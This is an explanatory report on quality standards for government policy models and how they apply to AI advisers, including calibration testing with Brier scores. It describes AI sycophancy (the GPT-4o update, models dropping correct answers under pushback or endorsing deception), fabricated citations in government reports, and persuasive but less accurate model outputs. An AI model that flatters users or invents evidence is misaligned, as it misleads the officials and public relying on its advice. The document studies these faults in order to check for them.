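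The guide covers six subjects: how analysts have framed the problem, whom they have involved, which indicators they have chosen, how good the available knowledge is, where the uncertainties lie, and how to report them. Analysts can also score the "pedigree" of an important input, for example by giving a parameter 4 if it rests on many direct measurements and 0 if it is a crude guess. A computed error range can't show this, because a guess may have a narrow range. AERIUS still gave farmers a figure with no margin of error, though the guide was written for the agency that advises on environmental policy, not for the ministry that issues the permit tool.

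The standards of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, deal mainly with how authors word their findings. Its 2010 guidance gives them two scales. The confidence scale has five steps, from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how much it agrees. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Authors should generally use this scale only when their confidence is high enough to support a number.

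The IPCC rates its confidence in the evidence separately from the likelihood of an outcome. Its 2021 report gives 2.5°C to 4°C as the likely range of long-term warming if carbon dioxide doubles, with high confidence. The IPCC therefore trusts the evidence behind the range, but accepts up to one chance in three that the true figure lies outside it. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people interpreted the likelihood words as closer to fifty-fifty than the IPCC intended, and interpreted them more accurately when the number appeared beside the word.

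### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance on the risks of using such models, and its central requirement was "effective challenge". Three agencies replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026 but kept the phrase. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who bring about appropriate changes, from a model's development to its monitoring in use. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get the model changed.

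Ordinary peer reviewers often lack standing, so an organisation can receive an excellent report on a model's faults and still keep using the model. A bank that followed the guidance would give its reviewers enough influence to get the faults fixed. Under the same guidance, a bank that must use a model in an emergency, before finishing the checks, should tell those who rely on it about its limitations and consider restricting its use. That would have been a reasonable rule for epidemic models in March 2020.

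The new version has much less force than the old one. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The law firm Davis Polk describes this as a deliberate change, since examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, but a bulletin from the OCC, one of the three agencies, says they will soon ask for information on how banks use these systems (*Model Risk Management*, 2026).

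### Sensitivity analysis with three parameters

Most of these standards call for sensitivity analysis, which analysts often do badly. Suppose a ministry offers free insulation to a million homes. Its model multiplies the number of homes that accept by the yearly saving per home minus the yearly inspection cost per home. The best guesses are that 20% of homes accept, each saves £200 a year and each costs £10 a year to inspect, so the net saving is 200,000 × £190, or £38 million a year. The analysts then change one parameter at a time.

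| Parameter | Range tried | Result at the low value | Result at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of homes accepting | 10% to 30% | £19m | £57m |
| Saving per home | £100 to £300 | £18m | £58m |
| Inspection cost per home | £8 to £12 | £38.4m | £37.6m |

The ministry should study how many people will accept and how much they will save, because both matter a great deal. The inspection cost hardly matters, so the ministry can leave it at £10.

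This method gives a range of £18 million to £58 million, which is too narrow because several parameters can be wrong at once. The result is £8.8 million if few homes accept, each saves little and inspections are expensive, and £87.6 million if all three turn out well. A better analysis varies the parameters together and works out how much of the spread each one causes. Across all eight combinations of low and high values, the saving per home accounts for about 46% of the variance, a standard measure of spread, and the share of homes accepting accounts for 42%. Nearly all of the remaining 12% comes from multiplying the two together. The inspection cost accounts for less than 0.1%.

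The ranking holds only for this question. If the ministry wanted to know how much to budget for inspectors, a cost of £12 rather than £8 would raise the answer by half, from £1.6 million to £2.4 million.

Real models have many more parameters, so analysts run them with thousands of random combinations of values. The researchers who tested CovidSim did this with 19 of its parameters. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019), Andrea Saltelli and his colleagues reviewed highly cited sensitivity analyses and found that 42% had not properly explored the possible combinations of inputs.

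### Questioning the frame and the motive

Even a perfect sensitivity analysis covers only the model that somebody chose to build, so varying the three parameters in the insulation example would not reveal several possible problems. The £200 saving might come from a manufacturer's laboratory tests, when the bills of families who already have insulation would show a smaller one. Some families will turn up the heating and have a warmer home instead of a smaller bill, which the model counts as a failure. And the ministry may have compared insulation with doing nothing because heat pumps would have come out ahead of insulation.

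Sensitivity auditing is a method for finding such problems. Saltelli, Ângela Guimarães Pereira, Jeroen van der Sluijs and Silvio Funtowicz set out seven rules for it in 2013. Auditors look for hidden assumptions and for mathematics used to impress. They check whether anyone has understated the uncertainty in the inputs to make the result look firm, or overstated it, as an industry opposed to regulation might. They also ask whether the modellers answered the right question, and for whom. The European Commission has since included the method in its guidance on assessing the effects of new laws.

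In June 2020, a few months into the pandemic, Saltelli and 21 co-authors published a manifesto in *Nature*, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*. One of the co-authors was Theodore Porter, the historian who explained why officials in weak positions like numbers. The group asked modellers to be careful about assumptions, hubris (adding detail that the data can't support), framing, the consequences of publishing a number, and what nobody knows. They wanted experts to be willing to say so when there is no number to give.

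The manifesto is good advice, but it sets no test that anyone can fail, so a modeller could agree with all of it and change nothing. Sensitivity auditing is more concrete, but it has no pass mark either. Every model depends on someone's choice of frame, and an opponent can always object to that choice. An auditor should therefore ask the same questions about the alternative.

### What the standards share, and how far people follow them

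| Shared demand | What somebody has to do | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| A stated purpose | Write down the question and judge the model against it | Government Analysis Function, EPA, Federal Reserve, Dutch guidance, sensitivity auditing |
| An independent check | Give the model to competent people who did not build it | Government Analysis Function, EPA, Federal Reserve, IPCC |
| Honest uncertainty | Find out what could be wrong and report it with the result | All of them, in different forms |
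| Effort in proportion to the stakes | Check more where an error would do more harm | Government Analysis Function, EPA, Federal Reserve, Dutch guidance |
| Continued checking | Look again when the data, the world or the use changes | Government Analysis Function, EPA, Federal Reserve |

The table leaves out openness to the public because the standards differ on it. British departments should publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year, a rule that the UK government's *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023) set out before the current edition of the Aqua Book. In British guidance "should" means that a department must comply or explain why not. A department may leave a model off the list for reasons such as national security, or because people might change their behaviour if they knew about it. The US banking guidance relies instead on people inside the bank, or hired by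 it, to challenge its models.

Britain has the best public evidence on whether officials follow the rules. Nine years after Macpherson's review, the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) examined the models that departments use for financial planning. Departments had 962 models on their registers of business-critical models, but they used at least six definitions of "business-critical". Only nine of the 17 departments surveyed had published a register since 2013, and only four had updated theirs since January 2017. The auditors looked for public information on a sample of 75 models and found none for 45, although the Treasury's rules make transparency the norm.

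Model checks were also less independent than they looked. In 12 case studies across four departments, a second analyst sometimes reviewed the model, but usually that analyst was from the same team. One department's accounts for 2020–21 contained errors of £800 million and £45 million from two models that nobody had independently verified. The department corrected the errors only because the auditors found them.

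Departments were weakest at handling uncertainty. They generally presented a single best estimate, and analysts who did test it often varied only the main assumptions. Decision-makers then planned around that estimate and showed little sign of preparing for other plausible outcomes. Twelve cases are too few to show how common this is, but the auditors concluded that the government as a whole relied too heavily on best estimates.

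These findings are older than the current Aqua Book, and some departments have improved. The tax authority, for example, now has a small team that reviews a sample of its important models. But an error in the school funding allocations for 2024–25 still got past the Department for Education's checks, and the department then published an independent review of the error. In the US, bank examiners' findings are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how well banks met the 2011 guidance, even when examiners were enforcing it.

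The National Audit Office attributed part of the British problem to a gap in responsibility. Three bodies had some role in the quality of government models, but the auditors could not find one accountable for checking whether departments followed the guidance.

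## Why do standards written for models not fit AI advisers as they stand?

The older standards assume that a policy model was built for a stated purpose, that its builder can list its assumptions, and that its equations stay the same until somebody edits them. By default, none of this is true of an AI adviser. But the AI errors that have embarrassed governments so far were much simpler, and ordinary checking would have caught most of them.

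### South Africa's invented references

South Africa published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026, shortly after its cabinet approved it. The draft proposed a National AI Commission, a regulator, an ethics board and an insurance fund to compensate people harmed by AI. The public had until 10 June to comment, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news agency.

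Then News24, a South African news outlet, looked up the 67 references and found that at least six did not exist, according to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*. The nonexistent articles were attributed to real journals, and editors at three of the journals confirmed that they had never published them.

The department at first said that the faulty references did not affect the policy's substance, African Insider reported. On 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft and conceded that the failure was "not a mere technical issue". He thought the most plausible explanation was that the draft included AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified (Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026)). In May he acknowledged that internal checks had missed the problem and that nobody had disclosed the use of AI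 in compiling the references, according to Dludla.

The department placed two officials on precautionary suspension, The Citizen reported. A panel of seven was to review the AI policy and replace its flawed citations in time for the cabinet to see a new version by November. By late October that date had slipped to March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 24 November that the officials redrafting the policy had told a parliamentary committee they had no mandate to discuss it.

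At five minutes per reference, one person could have checked all 67 in under six hours. The British rule that someone other than the analyst must check the work would have been enough here if the checker had tried to open the articles.

### Errors in reports that governments bought

In 2025 Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte AU$440,000 for a review of the computer system that applies automatic penalties to welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, found up to 20 errors in the review, including references to papers that did not exist and an invented quotation from a federal judge (Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025)). Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee.

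The department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code, but the errors came from more routine tasks. In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) explained that after finishing the review, staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They gave the AI the full list of sources, but some of the citations it returned were still wrong. Staff reviewed the output and corrected only some of the errors. In an apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

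More seriously, a local news outlet, the *Independent*, found that a nearly $1.6 million Deloitte report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador drew on made-up papers for its cost-effectiveness analyses (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Deloitte Canada replied that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and that correcting them would not affect the findings.

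The Australian department and Deloitte Canada both defended the recommendations this way, as the South African department did at first. They may be right, especially in Australia, where the review was based largely on examining the code. But if a recommendation still holds without the evidence given for it, it did not depend on that evidence. Rudge complained that the Australian report had used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy".

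Invented evidence also reaches legislators directly. An investigation by *The Guardian* found at least 39 research papers submitted to Australian parliamentarians that contained misreported studies or made-up references (Agence Science-Presse, *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA*, 2026). *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* (Downie, 2026) reports that some submissions to an Australian Senate inquiry into climate misinformation contained fake content generated by AI.

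### Why a false reference is the easy case

Invented references are probably the AI error that governments can most easily get rid of. Anyone with a library catalogue can check whether an article exists, and software can do much of this checking. An AI agent that searches the web can also open a paper before citing it, which a language model working from memory cannot do. But invented references are still spreading. The Next Web cites a study that found at least one suspect citation in 2.6% of academic papers published in 2025, up from 0.3% the year before.

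A reference can also be real but worthless. In February 2025, Google's AI search summaries cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, according to *New sources of inaccuracy*, a commentary on AI errors. A checker who confirmed only that the page existed would have accepted the citation.

An error in the analysis itself is even harder to catch. In November 2025 Deloitte told Wellington City Council in New Zealand that it had 330 more staff than it needed. It later emerged that the firm had counted some people twice, as employees and as vacancies, and had used three-year-old data (Wong (2026), in *Mayor*). Council papers put the surplus at 284 before allowing for other possible mistakes. The mayor said that AI had written "large chunks" of the report, but nobody has shown that AI caused the errors, and consultants also double-counted before language models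 existed. Deloitte stands by the report. Looking up the references would not have revealed the double counting, and someone had to go back to the staff records to find it.

### No equations to inspect

Analysts following the older standards write down each assumption and then vary it. In *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics*, Lau, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) explain what officials lose when analysts cannot do this. An official can read the contact rates and the rate at which immunity wanes in a traditional epidemic model. A deep-learning model may forecast cases just as well without showing why they are rising, but officials need to know the cause because waning immunity, changed behaviour and a new variant each require a different response. Lau and colleagues, who have built a deep-learning epidemic model themselves, want hybrids that keep some of the structure of traditional models.

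Researchers can see part of what happens inside a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which one of the company's models produced its answers. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An AI adviser can also give reasons for its answer on request, but those may not be the reasons that produced it.

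Analysts can still vary the evidence they give an AI adviser. Suppose the toll city's adviser estimates revenue of £128,000 from a study in which each pound of charge keeps away 5% of drivers. If an analyst replaces that study with one reporting 8%, the estimate should fall to £108,800. If it stays at £128,000, the adviser isn't basing it on the study, even if it cites it. This test is cruder than a sensitivity analysis because it covers only the evidence the analyst thought to change.

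### Answers that change with the wording

Besides varying from one run to the next, a language model's answer can change when the user words the question slightly differently.

Google researchers tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 86%. They concluded that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

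Which figure matters depends on how officials use the system. The higher one matters when one person asks one question. The lower one is a better guide to whether five departments will all get the right answer when each asks the same question in its own words. Small error rates also add up within a document. If errors are independent, a briefing that relies on 20 answers, each 97% likely to be right, has a 54% chance of containing no mistakes.

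The exam probably understates how well the models would do on typical government work, because the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. A ministry should worry more about models misreading charts, maps and scanned tables than written reports.

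Reproducing a policy model's result means running the code again and getting the same number, or the same average. With an AI adviser, it has to mean asking the same question many times, in several wordings, and reporting how often the answer changes.

### Changes that nobody announces

The Dutch government publishes updates to AERIUS, so a farmer's consultant can find out which version produced a figure. But an AI adviser that runs on a company's servers can change without its users knowing, and sometimes without the company knowing.

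In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic reported that from 5 August that year a fault sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which made some answers worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The model's name stayed the same throughout, and the company's own tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting.

The effects of deliberate changes can be just as hard to foresee. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests and a trial with users had both looked good, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

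Developers often let large customers stay on a fixed version, and a government should insist on one. A fixed version protects the government from most deliberate changes but not from server faults, and developers eventually retire old versions. Analysts should therefore check an AI adviser again even when nothing seems to have changed, in addition to following the British rule of checking a model again when they reuse it for a new question.

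### Advice that agrees with the person asking

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case of sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to give the answer its user seems to want. In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous, Jacob Goldberg and colleagues asked three leading models questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed the answers. The models changed their answers in about 58% of cases. Most of these changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, but in about 15% of all cases the models gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Those models are now old, and newer ones may change their answers less readily, but ministers dispute the advice they are given in a similar way every day.

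User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an AI adviser flatters its users. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering system more. A department that judges AI advisers by staff satisfaction could therefore choose one that flatters its staff.

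Human advisers flatter ministers too, so the older standards require the person who checks an analysis to be independent of the person who did it. That independence doesn't protect against an AI adviser's sycophancy if the checker types the minister's preferred conclusion into the same system. But an auditor can test an AI adviser by asking it the same question a hundred times as a supporter of the policy and a hundred times as an opponent, and counting how often the recommendation changes. This test would be harder to run on a civil servant, who would soon notice it.

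### Political lean and persuasive prose

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) collected about 180,000 judgements from 10,007 Americans on answers by 24 language models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. The study measured perceptions, and an answer can look partisan and still be accurate.

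*IssueBench* (2025), by Paul Röttger, Musashi Hinck and colleagues, tests what models write, using a set of 2.49 million realistic requests for help with writing on 212 political issues. The models showed persistent leanings that were strikingly similar from one model to another, and on a subset of issues they were closer to the views of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters.

Sensitivity auditors ask who chose the way a policy model frames a problem, and why. An AI adviser's slant may come from its training data without anyone having chosen it, so auditors have to measure the slant instead. They have to do this on the issues the department deals with, because a model that is slanted on abortion may be even-handed on fishing quotas.

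Fluent prose can hide weak evidence. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain talk with language models about 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Further training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. The models persuaded people mostly by packing their answers with information, and methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

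The researchers told these systems to persuade and tested them on members of the public, so the numbers won't apply to a memo for a minister. The mechanism might still apply, since a page with forty specific claims looks better researched than one with five and takes a reviewer eight times as long to check.

### Many officials relying on one system

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub got better forecasts by combining those of different teams, because the teams made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, 2025) tested whether language models also make different mistakes, using more than 350 of them. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.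 Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had made them.

A second AI model is a weaker check on the first than a second team of modellers would be. The problem is worse within a single system. If the 32 advisers in the United Arab Emirates' Cabinet AI Advisor all use the same language model, ministers learn little more from their agreement than from one adviser's answer.

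### What current systems do well

AI systems already do much analytic work better than older tools. OpenAI's agents can research a question online, analyse scientific data and plot the results, and they are improving quickly. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, against 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AI advisers can also build a conventional model. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Eser Aygün, Anastasiya Belyaeva and colleagues at Google describe a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and software keeps the versions that score best. For forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in the US, it produced 14 models that beat the combined forecast that the CDC used. The comparison was retrospective, whereas the human teams had to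 forecast without knowing what came next. Still, the models were ordinary code that an epidemiologist could read, test and reject.

That method needs a score to improve on, and much policy work has none. The research group Epoch AI tested models on work closer to this kind in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the employee standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so an official who chose between them on benchmark scores would have missed the difference.

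The faults Epoch found in the research tasks would matter in a ministry. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason not to let an AI adviser review itself.

### Which requirements carry over

Most standard-setters, like the US banking supervisors, have not yet filled the gap. The Australian Academy of Science noted that nobody had developed guidelines for using AI in science advice, so Australian government advisers had only general interim rules for AI. The older standards can supply a good part of what is missing, but how much depends on the job.

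| Job | Older requirements that still work | Requirements to adapt | Requirements to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising evidence | Have an independent person check a sample against the originals | Log what the system read and left out, as well as its assumptions | Reword the question and see whether the summary changes |
| Forecasting | Score forecasts against outcomes and a naive baseline | Start a new record when the version changes | Leave out past events that the system may have read about in training |
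| Building or running models | Check the code, vary the parameters together, log the assumptions | Name an official to sign off each parameter the agent chose | Run the agent again from scratch and compare the models it builds |
| Recommending | State the purpose and give critics the standing to force a change | Compare the advice with what officials wrote without the system | Ask as a supporter and as an opponent of the policy |
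| Drafting | Make one person accountable for approval | Check every factual claim, where a sample used to do | Limit the number of claims to what reviewers can check |

The standards need the fewest changes when an AI adviser builds a model, because the result is a policy model like any other. A department that wants to know how much a toll would raise should therefore ask the adviser to write the model and show the code, not just give a number. The standards need the most changes when the adviser makes recommendations. The purpose of a recommendation is often vague and no outcome will show whether it was right, so sycophancy and political lean can do the most damage there.

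Parker's idea of adequacy for a purpose fits an AI adviser well once the purpose is narrow enough. Her assessment includes the users' method, which for such an adviser covers its version, its standing instructions and the documents it can search. A department that changes any of these therefore has to assess the result as a different adviser.

The rule that checking should match the risk has a gap that the table does not cover. British departments judge the risk of each analysis separately. Suppose 200 officials use the same system for minor briefings, each needing only a quick check. If the system consistently leans one way on, say, the cost of regulation, it will push all 200 briefings in the same direction. The Dutch nitrogen floor has the same problem, because 200 small barns could each fall below it and together add a substantial amount of nitrogen. A register of business-critical models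 would miss this combined risk unless it also recorded which language model each use relies on.

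## How can an AI adviser's calibration be measured?

Officials can test an adviser's stated confidence by recording its claims and later counting how many proved true. A fair count needs more outcomes than most departments collect. Much policy advice can never be checked this way, because it concerns choices that ministers reject.

### The Brier score and its three parts

A test that marks predictions only as right or wrong ignores the stated confidence. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gives the example of one model that puts an event at 55% and another that puts it at 95%. Both predict that it will happen, but an official would prepare very differently for each forecast.

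The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes the probability into account. For each claim, an analyst subtracts the outcome (1 if the claim proved true, 0 if not) from the stated probability and squares the result, then averages over all the claims. Lower scores are better. An 80% claim scores 0.04 if it proves true and 0.64 if it doesn't, and an adviser that always answers 50% scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

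Exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse. An adviser that estimates an event is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). If it reports 90% instead, its expected score is 0.25. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if an adviser can get the best expected score only by reporting its actual estimate.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability measures the gap between the adviser's stated probabilities and how often its claims prove true, so zero is perfect calibration. Resolution measures how well the adviser separates likely claims from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

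Suppose an adviser makes 100 claims, 50 at 80% and 50 at 30%, and exactly half of the 100 prove true.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Proved true | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.005 | 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.02 |
| 30% | 50 | 15 (30%) | 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.3)² = 0 | 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.02 |
| Total | 100 | 50 (50%) | 0.005 | 0.04 |

Uncertainty is the overall rate times one minus that rate, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The Brier score is therefore 0.005 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.215, which equals the average of the 100 squared errors.

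An adviser that answered 50% to all 100 questions would have a reliability of zero, because half of the claims proved true. Its resolution would also be zero, so it would score 0.25, which is worse than the overconfident adviser's score. It would be perfectly calibrated but useless, since a minister could not tell from its answers which claims were more likely to be true than others.

Overconfidence raised that adviser's Brier score by only 0.005, but it could still lead to bad decisions. If a ministry cancels projects whose chance of failure exceeds 75%, it would cancel all 50 that the adviser put at 80%, although their true failure rate was 70%. For this reason, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports calibration error separately from the Brier score.

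Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are also not comparable. If only 5% of events in a set happen, an adviser that always answers 5% scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual events. An official should ask how much an adviser improved on the base rate for the same questions. In the worked example, the improvement is 14%.

### How many claims a test needs

In the example, 35 of the 50 claims made with 80% confidence proved true. The shortfall may reflect overconfidence, but a perfectly calibrated adviser would get 35 or fewer right about one time in sixteen by chance.

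To plan a test, an analyst decides how often to accept a false alarm (usually 5%) and how often the test should catch a real fault (usually 80%, which statisticians call its power). If "80%" claims really come true 70% of the time, the number of resolved claims needed is

((1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 137

Here 1.96 and 0.842 are the standard values for a 5% significance level and 80% power, and 0.1 is the gap the test has to detect. If the true rate is 75%, the gap halves to 0.05 and the test needs about 528 claims.

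These figures assume that the claims are independent. Claims about ten towns in the same flu season are not independent, because one mild winter can make them all wrong. If claims come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the analyst needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many claims, or about 384 instead of 137.

A department that collected two resolved 80% claims a week would need about 16 months to reach 137 and more than three and a half years to reach 384. The supplier would probably have replaced the model by then, and the count would have to start again. An AI adviser can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so a department can collect resolved claims faster by adding questions that resolve quickly, such as the number of asylum applications next month. But an adviser that is well calibrated on those questions may not be well calibrated on more unusual ones that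 take longer to resolve.

Calibration is even harder to measure for rare disasters. If events that an adviser gives a 1% chance happen 2% of the time, detecting the error takes nearly 1,000 claims whose outcomes are known.

### AI forecasters against experts and the public

The newest comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that compares AI bots with its best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question in the summer 2026 round, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by about 20 points.

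The spring round was a well-designed comparison of bots with professional forecasters. Metaculus asked 173 bots 297 questions about events in the following months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. The professionals answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It picked the ten best bots using only the other questions. On the 99 shared questions, this team trailed the professionals by 1.25 points, with a 95% range from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. Ninety-nine questions are too few to show that the two teams are equal, but enough to rule out a gap as large as the one in 2025.

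An official choosing one system should also look at the individual results. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer round. A team of all 274 bots trailed by about 12 points, so AI systems as a group forecast much worse than the best ones do.

ForecastBench, the other main test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. When it began in 2024, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best language model 0.122, according to a table in *Foresight Arena* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd by October 2025. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters,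 and that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

Good Judgment raises two objections in *Not So Fast*: the human scores date from a single round in July 2024, and the superforecasters worked largely alone in that round, though they normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its adjustment for the age of the scores gets less reliable with time. Metaculus, however, recruits professionals afresh for each round and also finds a close contest, so the old baseline can't explain the whole result.

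The other objection is that AI systems may copy the market price, which ForecastBench shows to forecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, found that 442 of 527 entries scored worse than the price they were given. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for running so many tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own simpler models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% earns 50 and submitting the price unchanged earns 70.9.

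Most questions a ministry asks have no market price, so it should test its adviser without one. Where a good forecast already exists, the AI may add only a little. On 4,974 questions in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best language model alone had a Brier score of 0.095, against 0.076 for an existing outside forecast (lower is better). Combining the two improved on the outside forecast by about 3%.

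Yes-or-no questions can also miss a serious fault that appears when models forecast ranges. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had about 30 models give ranges for quantities that grow explosively and then change course, including COVID-19 cases in 60 countries and American house prices before the crash. The more capable models gave worse long-term forecasts, because they raised the top of their ranges to follow the growth. Given Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but it still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

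In the same researchers' tests on a strategy game, the more capable models did better when the researchers converted the same forecasts into yes-or-no answers. A health ministry using Brier scores could therefore choose the model that is worst at turning points, where the human teams in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub also failed. Telling the models which country's COVID-19 figures they were given removed the problem, though they may have been remembering the pandemic. Naming the subject did not help with forecasts of hyperinflation.

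Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI's progress every year. One of his examples is from the summer of 2026, when they gave AI a 5% chance of solving that year one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard mathematical problems.

### Predicting experiments before the results are out

Researchers can test how well AI advisers judge what a programme will achieve by asking them to predict trials whose results nobody has published.

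Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models without web access the plans that economists had registered before their studies. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all on randomised trials, though the full set also included studies of school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food stamps.

The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, predicted 862 results from 21 papers released after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is less than one point on a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points. Many programmes have small effects, so a fair test also needs simple baselines. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average of the other papers.

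Vivalt also tested calibration by asking each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time for five models, but only 65% of the time for GPT-5.1, the oldest. Predictions with wider ranges had larger errors, so the width of a range was a useful sign of how far off a prediction was likely to be.

The 862 predictions are a smaller sample than they appear, because predictions about the same paper tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation within a paper were 0.2, as in the flu example, they would carry about as much information as 96 independent predictions. Vivalt allows for this by weighting papers equally, and dropping any one paper barely changed Astra's score. Selection is a bigger worry, because only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions that models wrote survived matching to a published number and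 the other checks. Well-documented trials may also be the easiest to predict.

Human forecasters are not a very strong benchmark for an AI adviser. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found that people overestimated treatment effects on average, and that more confident forecasters were less accurate. Their evidence was 53,298 forecasts on 100 projects, 66 of which had results.

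An earlier test shows why correlation is a poor substitute for calibration. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, but the predictions were systematically too large. An adviser that predicted exactly double every true effect would have a perfect correlation, yet it could lead a treasury to fund programmes whose costs exceed their benefits.

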